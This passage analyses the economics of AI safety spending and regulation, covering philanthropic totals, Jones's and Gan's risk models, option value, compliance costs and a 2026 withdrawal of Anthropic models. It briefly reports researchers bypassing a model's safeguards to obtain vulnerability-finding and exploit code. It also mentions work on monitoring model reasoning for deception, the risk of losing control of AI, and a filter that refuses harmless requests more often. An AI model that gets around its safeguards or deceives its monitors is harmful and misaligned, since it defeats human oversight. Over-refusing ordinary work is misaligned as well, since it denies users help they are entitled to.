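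*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on Anthropic's stock-market filing, which allows a rough conversion into dollars. The company reports spending $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that 73% were all research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. Some of the 73% went to serving free users, so the real figure may well be lower. Even so, one company's spending on computing for safety could be comparable to Coefficient Giving's total spending on AI safety.

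Published research cannot replace disclosures by AI companies of the resources they devote to safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tried to answer its title question from public material, but a commenter objects that companies publish little of the work that improves their best models. Safety therefore makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

All this is small compared with investment in AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes hundreds of billions of dollars a year in capital spending on AI computing. The philanthropic total is less than 1% of even $200 billion. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded", but it was written to recruit other donors and predates the large increase in 2026.

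If AI disappointed investors, some of this spending would shrink by itself. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied quoted a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Many of the largest donors have much of their wealth in AI, so their giving would fall too. Another reply suggests this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less then.

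Share prices offer only some reassurance about overspending on AI safety, because they are a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. AI could be as profitable as electricity and spread as slowly, in which case donors would stay rich and could keep paying for protection against a sudden jump in AI capabilities that never came.

### How much would be worth spending?

The economist Charles Jones thinks the right amount is far larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

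He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. People could also see the danger from Covid in daily death counts, and many stayed at home to protect themselves. A government that wanted money for AI safety would have to ask people to pay for protection against something that has never happened.

Jones's main argument uses the value of about $10 million that US agencies assign to a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. This calculation doesn't rely on any concern for future generations.

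His model has a single person who stands for everybody and has an income to divide between consumption, c, and reducing the risk from AI, x. After a period of T years, a disaster either kills everyone or doesn't happen. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of survivors' remaining life, and β reduces that value slightly because it comes later. Spending more lowers consumption today but improves the chance of enjoying the rest of life.

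The risk falls with spending along a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by asking what share ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
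| Extinction risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, ξ | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million (about 180 years of consumption) | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, this would be nearly $5 trillion a year. The best share falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation the size of the present one.

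Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said the best amount was at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but that he couldn't give an exact number.

The 8.1% figure is the average of the amounts that people would choose if they knew which run was real, so it is not itself a recommendation. A government that doesn't know has to choose one amount for all the runs, and would waste the whole sum in those where spending achieves nothing.

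Jones also takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. He cites a broader framework by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner for weighing AI's benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

### When the best amount is zero

The runs in which the best amount to spend is zero are the most relevant to a gradual world, where the risk of sudden extinction is presumably very low. Zero is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

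The benefit of the first dollar depends on how fast the risk falls at the start of the curve, how much of the risk is removable, and what survival is worth. At the start of the curve, α is roughly ξT. Survival is worth about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and value later years slightly less. In Jones's model, the first dollar is therefore worth spending if

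ξT × φδ₀ × 120 > 1

With his baseline values for everything except the risk, δ₀, this is 5 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 120, or 300δ₀. Spending is worthwhile if δ₀ is above 1/300, or about 0.33%. Approximating α as 5 is rather crude, since its exact value is 6.9. Using the exact value lowers the threshold to 0.24%.

Suppose extinction is possible only if AI progress is discontinuous, and the risk in that case is 1%. If discontinuous progress has probability p, the expected risk is p × 1%. Spending is then worthwhile if p is above about one third by the approximation, or one quarter by exact calculation. Above the threshold, the best amount rises steeply. Solving Jones's equation gives about 0.6% of GDP when p is 25%, 2.7% when it is 30%, and 8.3% when it is 50%. Two advisers whose estimates of p differ by five percentage points could therefore disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars a year about how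 much to spend.

Both thresholds are probably about ten times too low. Spending in Jones's model continues for ten years, but the equation sets it against only one year's consumption. In his baseline, the person in the model spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, a total of 1.58 years of GDP, to remove two thirds of the removable risk, even though removing all of it is worth only about 0.6 years of GDP.

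If the sacrifice is counted in all ten years, the first dollar is worth spending only if the expected risk is above roughly 2.3%. A discontinuous world with a 1% extinction risk would then justify no spending at Jones's baseline effectiveness, even if that world were certain to arrive. If the extinction risk were 10%, the discontinuous world would need a probability of about one quarter to justify any spending. The simulations contain the same mismatch, so more than a third of them should produce an optimal spending level of zero, and the average should be well below 8.1%.

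People who fear a jump usually think the risk is higher than 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. So the corrected threshold doesn't rule out large spending, but a government can no longer justify it on the grounds that even a 1% risk would be enough.

### Does safety spending work?

Jones has no data on how much safety a dollar buys, and his results depend heavily on what he assumes about this. If spending could remove only 20% of the risk instead of 50%, the optimal amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%. If either φ or ξ were a fifth of its baseline value, his approximate condition would put optimal spending at zero.

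The guess is hard to interpret. A year of US GDP is about $31 trillion, and no one knows what safety research on that scale would look like or who would do it. The curve is also a poor guide to small budgets, because it falls so smoothly that the hundredth billion dollars achieves almost as much as the first. But research funders try to back the most promising projects first, so the first billions should achieve much more than the same amount spent as part of an enormous programme.

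Philanthropists will give $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, or about $5 for each American. If a life is worth $10 million, the spending is worthwhile as long as it reduces each American's chance of death by at least one in two million. If AI is dangerous only when progress is discontinuous, and the probability of that is 10%, the spending would have to reduce the risk in that case by one in 200,000. This calculation includes only American lives, but a disaster on this scale would kill people everywhere.

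Nobody can prove that current research meets this standard, but the standard is low. On Jones's curve, $1.8 billion would reduce a 1% risk by only about one in five million, so someone who trusted the curve at small amounts would reject even today's budget. Someone who thinks the first few thousand researchers matter more than the curve implies could accept a budget many times larger than today's. Neither view supports spending several per cent of GDP, because there is no evidence yet that safety research still works well after the best projects are funded.

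### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Safety researchers also need computing power, which an AI company has to take from other uses. Gan models a company that initially puts 50% of its computing power into making its AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating coding to beating top experts at everything. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgment that at full speed this carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

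The danger at any moment, per month, is

[h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S)

The first part, h, is the risk from each month spent with AI at its current level, because a dangerous system in use has repeated chances to do harm. The second part is the risk from each increase in capability, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. Both rise as AI becomes more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and increasing S by about 0.69 halves all the remaining danger.

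More computing power builds safety knowledge faster, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from things like watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

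If the company takes the extra computing power for safety from customers, its AI advances on the original timetable, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes the power from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new level of capability, but people are exposed to the current level for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the computing power freed when capability research ends.

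A company can take computing power for safety work from its customers' current service or from capability research. The better source depends on how much of the company's computing power customers could use once that research finishes. If they could immediately use all of it, they would lose a lot from a delay, so the company should take the power from their current service. If they could use none of it, the company should take power from capability research as well. Under Gan's main assumptions, the break-even point comes when customers would get 63.5% of computing power after the research finishes.

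The answer also depends on how much the company already spends on research. If research's share is above about 64%, a small cut delays research so little that it is always better to take computing power from research than from customers. Anthropic's share is 73%, although that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models. Gan concludes that, on these accounts, computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research, even though this slows it, and not from customers who already get less computing power than they would buy.

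In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If the company gives safety a constant share of its computing power, this lets it raise that share from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57.7%. If the company starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and cuts back later, the chance falls to 51%. Starting high works better because knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less when the computing power is diverted before the models are very useful.

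The same sacrifice buys much less when the danger is low to begin with:

| Chance of disaster at full speed | After giving up 11.5% of service | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

In every row, safety research removes about half of the accumulated risk, and the loss to customers is the same. At a 0.1% risk, which would be closer to what supporters of the gradual view expect, the same proportional cut would lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. A company that made this sacrifice in a gradual world would have given its customers worse service for a very small reduction in risk.

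The model's emphasis on early spending is a weaker argument for moving computing power today than it seems, because the model measures time from when AI can automate coding. "Early" therefore means soon after that milestone, which people could observe. A company could wait for the milestone before cutting service to customers, as long as it had researchers ready to use the extra computing power.

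Gan's results also depend on how effective safety research is. He sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of disaster from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% for a regime based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and Gan assumes a pause would have the same effect. With research a quarter as productive and nearly the same allocation, safety work removes about 12% of the accumulated danger instead of 37%. If people learned nothing from safety research, moving computing power to it from capability could increase the danger, since they would spend more time with risky systems.

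### Choosing before anyone knows what works

Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares in advance without knowing how well safety research works. He describes 13 possibilities. In some, research is more or less productive than expected, or what people learn from weak models partly fails to apply to stronger ones. In others, danger continues after AI reaches its final level, or safety research also makes AI more capable. The regulator chooses by minimax regret, which means minimizing the largest regret across the possibilities. Regret is how much higher the chance of disaster is than it would have been if the regulator had chosen with full knowledge.

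In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, the regulator loses almost nothing by not knowing productivity. The shares it chooses are always within 0.28 percentage points of the best shares it could have chosen. Productivity changes how much danger remains, but it barely changes which feasible division of computing power is best.

A regulator's ignorance does more harm when safety work also makes AI more capable. The work then causes less delay and smaller losses for customers than the regulator expected, so an informed regulator would have done more of it. With the 11.5% sacrifice, the largest regret is 5.9 percentage points if customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees, and 4.9 if they can use none of it. Safety and capability research often overlap. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as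 alignment research and helped turn the models into popular products. If progress is gradual, this overlap is a benefit because safety money also pays for useful technology, though someone who expects a sudden jump may see it as part of the danger.

This result is good news for anyone who already expects a dangerous takeoff, but it provides little evidence about whether one is coming. All 13 cases assume the same rapid advance, and even in the safest case the chance of disaster at full speed is 51%. None of the cases involves gradual progress, so the test can't measure the regret of preparing for a jump that doesn't happen.

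The risk of disaster can also be high even when regret is low. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the chosen shares have zero regret because no allowed choice would have done better, but the chance of disaster is still 99%. Gan considers only constant shares in this test, and a regulator who could adjust them while learning might do much better.

### Other uses for the money and the people

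Safety spending looks cheap compared with consumption in a rich country, because that consumption does relatively little good. Some donors have better alternatives. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by their results, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. At that price, $1.8 billion could save 360,000 lives a year.

To match this in expected lives saved, AI safety would have to reduce the risk of extinction for the world's 8 billion people by about one in 22,000. If only a discontinuous world is dangerous and its probability is 10%, the risk in that world would have to fall by one in 2,200, or about 0.05 percentage points. This test is much harder to pass than the one based on what Americans would pay for their own safety, and it ignores people who might live in the future, whom many safety donors care about a great deal.

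The comparison also overstates how much good the money would have done elsewhere. Health charities probably couldn't absorb another $1.8 billion a year at the same cost per life saved, and much of the money wouldn't go to them anyway. A foundation with a stake in OpenAI or an Anthropic employee with new wealth might otherwise have given to something else or kept the money. Coefficient Giving, however, could plausibly fund health instead, since AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports and the organization grew partly out of GiveWell. If AI progress turns out to be gradual and safety research prevents little harm, the deaths this money could have prevented will be a far larger loss than any wasted computing power.

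The cost in people is smaller than it may look. Perhaps 10 to 100 people work full-time on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models for signs of deception, one of the better-known lines of safety research. Many of them could otherwise be making AI more capable or working in another technical field. Their pay already reflects part of what they could produce elsewhere, so adding their lost output to their salaries counts that part twice. However, salaries understate what society gives up when people take large pay cuts to work on safety.

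Spending the money well also takes experienced people. Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff for AI safety and may give away more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. If the number of good projects doesn't grow as quickly, the extra grants will go to weaker ones, and the average dollar will buy less safety. That would be a loss whether AI progress is gradual or discontinuous.

### Are present harms being neglected?

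Critics of the field argue that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and invasions of privacy. If AI progress is gradual, such harms make up most of the damage, so neglecting them would be one of the main drawbacks of preparing for a sudden jump.

The evidence on public opinion goes against the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Some headlines warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and others described its present effects on society or its benefits. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about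 present harms than about catastrophe.

That shows what people think just after reading a headline, not how a foundation divides its budget or a legislature its time. Money for AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, but this alone doesn't mean that work on bias or privacy lost funding. A fair test would follow the same funders over several years and check whether their grants for present harms fell as their safety grants rose.

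The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers model safety, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Finding out why a hospital's prediction tool fails may help today's patients and also teach researchers something about how later systems go wrong.

Crowding out seems most likely in politics. A legislature can pass only a few technology laws in a session, and a long fight over frontier models may use up the time and goodwill that a privacy law would need. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported before the American elections that safety donors were putting money directly into campaigns. The funders' grant totals don't include campaign money, so preparation costs more than $1.8 billion in total. Nobody knows which other AI laws would have passed without this spending, so whether it crowded any out is still a guess.

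### Research that keeps its value

Early safety research may become useless when AI systems change. In one of Gan's 13 cases, early knowledge loses half its protective value by the time AI reaches its final level. With the chosen shares, the chance of disaster is then 77%, compared with 58% if all the knowledge carries over. The waste is more obvious if progress is gradual, because researchers could have waited and studied the later systems directly.

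How long safety research stays useful depends on what it assumes about AI. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while models reason in language that people can read and the text reflects what they are doing. A new model design could end that line of work almost immediately. Work on removing dangerous knowledge from a model without retraining it may have to be redone if later models store knowledge differently.

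Methods tend to stay useful longer than results. METR has had to replace its tasks with harder ones as models improved, but it can still measure AI agents by how long the tasks take skilled people. A long series of measurements also becomes more useful with age, and nobody can collect it later.

Trained people may be the longest-lasting result of safety spending. A researcher who has spent five years finding faults in today's models can usually start work on a new kind of model within months, while a government facing a sudden jump in AI capabilities couldn't train hundreds of such people in time. If the jump never comes, these researchers can work on ordinary failures such as the sepsis tool's, or move to other technical jobs. A funder who wants to limit regret therefore has reason to pay for training and methods now, and to hold back most of the money meant for studying particular systems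 until those systems exist.

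## Delayed benefits and rules that are hard to reverse

Training researchers is cheap compared with holding back a useful technology. Suppose AI would raise American economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year. If a government delayed that increase by one year, output would be about 0.6% lower in every later year than without the delay. In an economy of $31 trillion, that is nearly $190 billion a year, or about 100 times what philanthropists will give to AI safety in 2026. If AI progress is gradual, the country would lose this output to avoid a danger that may have been small.

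The 2.6% figure is cautious because Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, take it from the low end of a forecast of how much AI and other automation will add to growth by 2040.

A pause on frontier development would cost less than this at first. Most firms adopt AI slowly, so they could keep gaining for years from existing models, and a better model next year might add little to that year's output. The loss would grow as firms caught up with what existing models can do. It would come soonest in fields such as drug research, where users may already want more capable models.

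### How much risk is growth worth?

Two years before his paper on safety spending, Charles Jones asked when people should use a dangerous AI at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g of 10% a year, but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. People should keep using it as long as

v(c) < g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year and value a year of life at around $250,000, so v(c) is about 6. If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10 and the AI is worth using. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5 and people should never switch the AI on.

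As people get richer, they have more to lose and v(c) rises, so eventually they should stop running the AI. The stopping time depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 and δ is 1%, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

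In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk they should accept. The first row comes from applying Jones's equation to growth of 2.6%, and the other rows are his own results.

| What AI brings | Acceptable risk if γ = 2 | Acceptable risk if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.6% instead of 2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Growth of 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
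| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10%, and death rates fall by half | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Halving the death rate, however, would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and people could reasonably accept a much larger risk of death for a chance at another century of life.

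Jones notes that AI is most likely to be dangerous when it would also bring enormous benefits. If progress is gradual, the danger and the benefits are probably both smaller. An AI that adds 0.6 percentage points to growth is worth having only if the extinction risk is below about 1%, but people who expect gradual progress generally think the risk is far lower than that. By their estimates, giving up the AI would be a mistake even though its benefits are modest.

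His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people would consider extinction much worse. The model also compares using AI with doing without it, while most advocates of restraint want a delay. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds the option to pause while AI becomes safer. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it was not in the original.

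### Adopting slowly in order to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman study a delay of this kind. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. A sector should switch when

current gain > μ × λ × η × loss if the disaster happens and the sector is stuck

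The estimated probability that the technology is dangerous is currently μ. If it is dangerous, λ is the chance that the disaster comes in a given year, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back when it does. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should adopt the technology over time.

In their example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be stuck with it. The damage in each would be one to five times its output. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more caution because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when the eventual gains are large.

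These long waits depend partly on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, so an early adopter gains almost nothing. Solving Acemoglu and Lensman's equations for the slower case shows that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, and by then it is still only about 11% better than the old one. The waits depend even more on the starting belief, μ. If μ were 2% instead of 20%, full adoption would take about 14 years.

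Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Epic's sepsis tool is a counterexample, because its failures became clear only when hospitals used it. If people learn mainly from use, a general delay postpones the evidence along with the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that learning from use could justify early experiments in a few sectors. They add that faster adoption can be best if other rules prevent misuse.

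They make a stronger case for some regulation than for a delay of any particular number of years. A firm that bears only part of the harm it causes will adopt the technology too early. One remedy they propose is to let sectors with little potential for harm choose freely when to adopt it, while delaying the most dangerous uses. If AI turned out to be safe, society would lose much less than under a general pause, because accountants and designers would have had the technology all along.

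### Delay as a risk to people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these figures, if the only aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today, launching a superintelligence is better than never launching one as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

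A delay lets safety research reduce the risk, but some people die while they wait. Leaving out a small term for the years they live in the meantime, it is worth waiting as long as

s × P > m × (1 − P)

Delaying the launch of superintelligence gives researchers time to reduce the risk that it kills everyone, but people die of other causes in the meantime. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and a person's yearly chance of dying from something else is 2.5%, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, about eight months if it starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

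If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile would fall from 97% to 33%. On the same model, people who could wait for safety research should then do so until the risk fell to about 6%. Caring less about distant years also favours waiting in the basic model. Counting future generations could change the answer much more, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

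His model implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65. Much of the disagreement is about how large the risk is and whether the promised cures would arrive.

If AI progress is gradual, a cure for ageing would not arrive suddenly. New treatments would still go through clinical trials, so it would be wrong to attribute all 170,000 daily deaths to delay. But even if AI eventually prevented only 1% of deaths, a pause that put that off by a year would mean about 620,000 more people died.

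### Option value

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose a regulator can release a new kind of AI now or wait a year to learn whether it is safe. Release brings a benefit of 4 in the first year and, if the AI is safe, another 80 later. There is a 10% chance that the AI is dangerous, in which case releasing it now would do permanent harm of 100. These figures are invented.

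Releasing the AI now has an expected value of 4 + 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 66. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 = 72, because the regulator will then release the AI only if it is safe, so waiting is better. If the regulator could withdraw a dangerous AI and limit the harm to 20, releasing it now would be worth 74, which is better than waiting.

This calculation assumes that the regulator will lift the ban once it knows the AI is safe. If the chance that the ban stays anyway is more than one in twelve, releasing the AI now is better. The potential waste is larger in a gradual world. If the chance of danger is only 1%, a one-year delay that ends on time loses 3 on average, while a permanent ban loses about 80, so most of the possible regret comes from failing to lift the ban.

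Rules meant to be temporary can last for several reasons. Officials may be blamed for any accident that follows if they lift a ban, but few people will blame them for a medicine that was never invented because they kept it. Firms that have already paid to comply may welcome a rule that keeps out new competitors. A ban can also prevent people from gaining the experience that would show it is unnecessary. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a brief moratorium that gradually becomes permanent.

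He also lists the possibility that computer chips and algorithms keep improving while a pause bars anyone from training a larger model. When the pause ended, companies could make several years' progress at once. The pause would then have caused the jump it was supposed to prevent, even though AI might have advanced more steadily without it.

Firms may also respond to rules that don't yet exist. In a 2024 paper on AI adoption, the economist Joshua Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. A government that talks for years about banning a technology could lose some of its benefits even if it never passes a law.

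### Extraordinary interventions

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because officials expect harm, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order. They propose requiring stronger justification for measures that have more of these marks.

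They are especially critical of attempts to limit who can have dangerous AI. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would have to control openly published models and then perhaps approve every release. Officials would end up deciding which AI research and products the public could see.

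Such a policy also depends on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail everywhere at once, and a country that had relied on it might have few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, for example by better protecting hospitals and power grids.

Their point about timing is less persuasive if AI capabilities can jump. They say that limiting access gains a few months at most, which they accept defenders could use to prepare. If a jump takes less than a year, a few months could be a large part of the time available. If progress is gradual, the same few months matter little, while the powers officials needed to gain them could last for decades.

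### The encryption controls

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the American attempt to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Companies could generally sell abroad only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours by trying values on the university's idle computers.

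Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use encryption to hide their messages. They proposed back doors that would let the government read encrypted communications, and they opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who had written a free encryption program. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

The government undid the controls in stages. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. Programmers challenged the rules in court as a restriction on speech and won several rulings. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export strong encryption to most of the world.

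Nobody measured the full cost. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group in Washington, forecast that the controls would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, but the government lifted most of them before the five years were over. Some of the damage lasted much longer. Many websites still supported the weak export keys in 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the rule, when researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

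This history supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that extraordinary rules are slow to remove. It also shows that people can remove them, at least when a rich industry and determined civil-liberties lawyers want them gone. It is a weaker guide to whether AI restrictions are justified, because encryption mainly protects people, and its opponents feared that the police would lose evidence, not that one mistake could cause a permanent catastrophe.

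### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A much shorter restriction came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for selected organisations that defend computer systems, with fewer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

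Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models that were already available could do the same. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

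The order had all three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It was based on anticipated harm, it restricted a company and its customers because of what hackers might do, and it involved very little process. The government hadn't published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

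The best evidence on the cost of temporarily losing the best model comes from software developers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared developers who lost and regained Fable 5 with others who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, throughout. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on a well-known programming test and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, but the study concluded that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done. If the second-best model is nearly as useful, developers lose little by going without the best one for a few weeks.

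That result fits the view that better models take time to affect the economy. But developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing access, so they had little time to change how they worked. The study also covers only one kind of work and doesn't measure what defenders could have done with Mythos 5. A restriction lasting several years would also hold back each later model, and the gap between what people had and what they could have had would keep growing.

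Investors may have had more to lose than users. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated during the ban that Anthropic's value could fall to about $627 billion within 90 days in a bad case. FutureSearch raised that figure to about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's modelled values. Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

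Some effects lasted beyond 1 July. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming. This is a minor inconvenience for a developer fixing an ordinary bug, but it continues every day and nobody measures the total.

### What it costs to comply

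The direct costs of ordinary regulation are usually much smaller than the cost of a long delay. In 2021 the European Commission estimated how much its proposed AI Act would add to the price of a typical high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or policing. For a system costing about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, or about 5% to 9% of the price in total.

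The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the Center had used a figure meant for firms that met none of the requirements beforehand. Careful firms already test their products and keep records, so the law adds less to their costs. All these estimates are forecasts made before legislators added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

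California's frontier AI law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If one of them employed 100 people solely for this work, at $500,000 each, it would cost $50 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. These staffing figures are hypothetical, but even several times as much would be affordable for a company of Anthropic's size. The same duties could be a serious burden for a small firm, which is a good reason for a revenue threshold.

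Laws like these could still cause large losses if they delay products or discourage firms from making them. Compliance budgets leave out these losses, and no one's accounts record the products a company abandoned or the useful tool a hospital never received.

### Early rules and crisis rules

A government might wait until it can see the danger because early rules can be wrong and hard to repeal, but it may then have to write the rules in a crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. By the time Congress passed it, the law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Congress fixed the bad first draft through its normal process, which took time.

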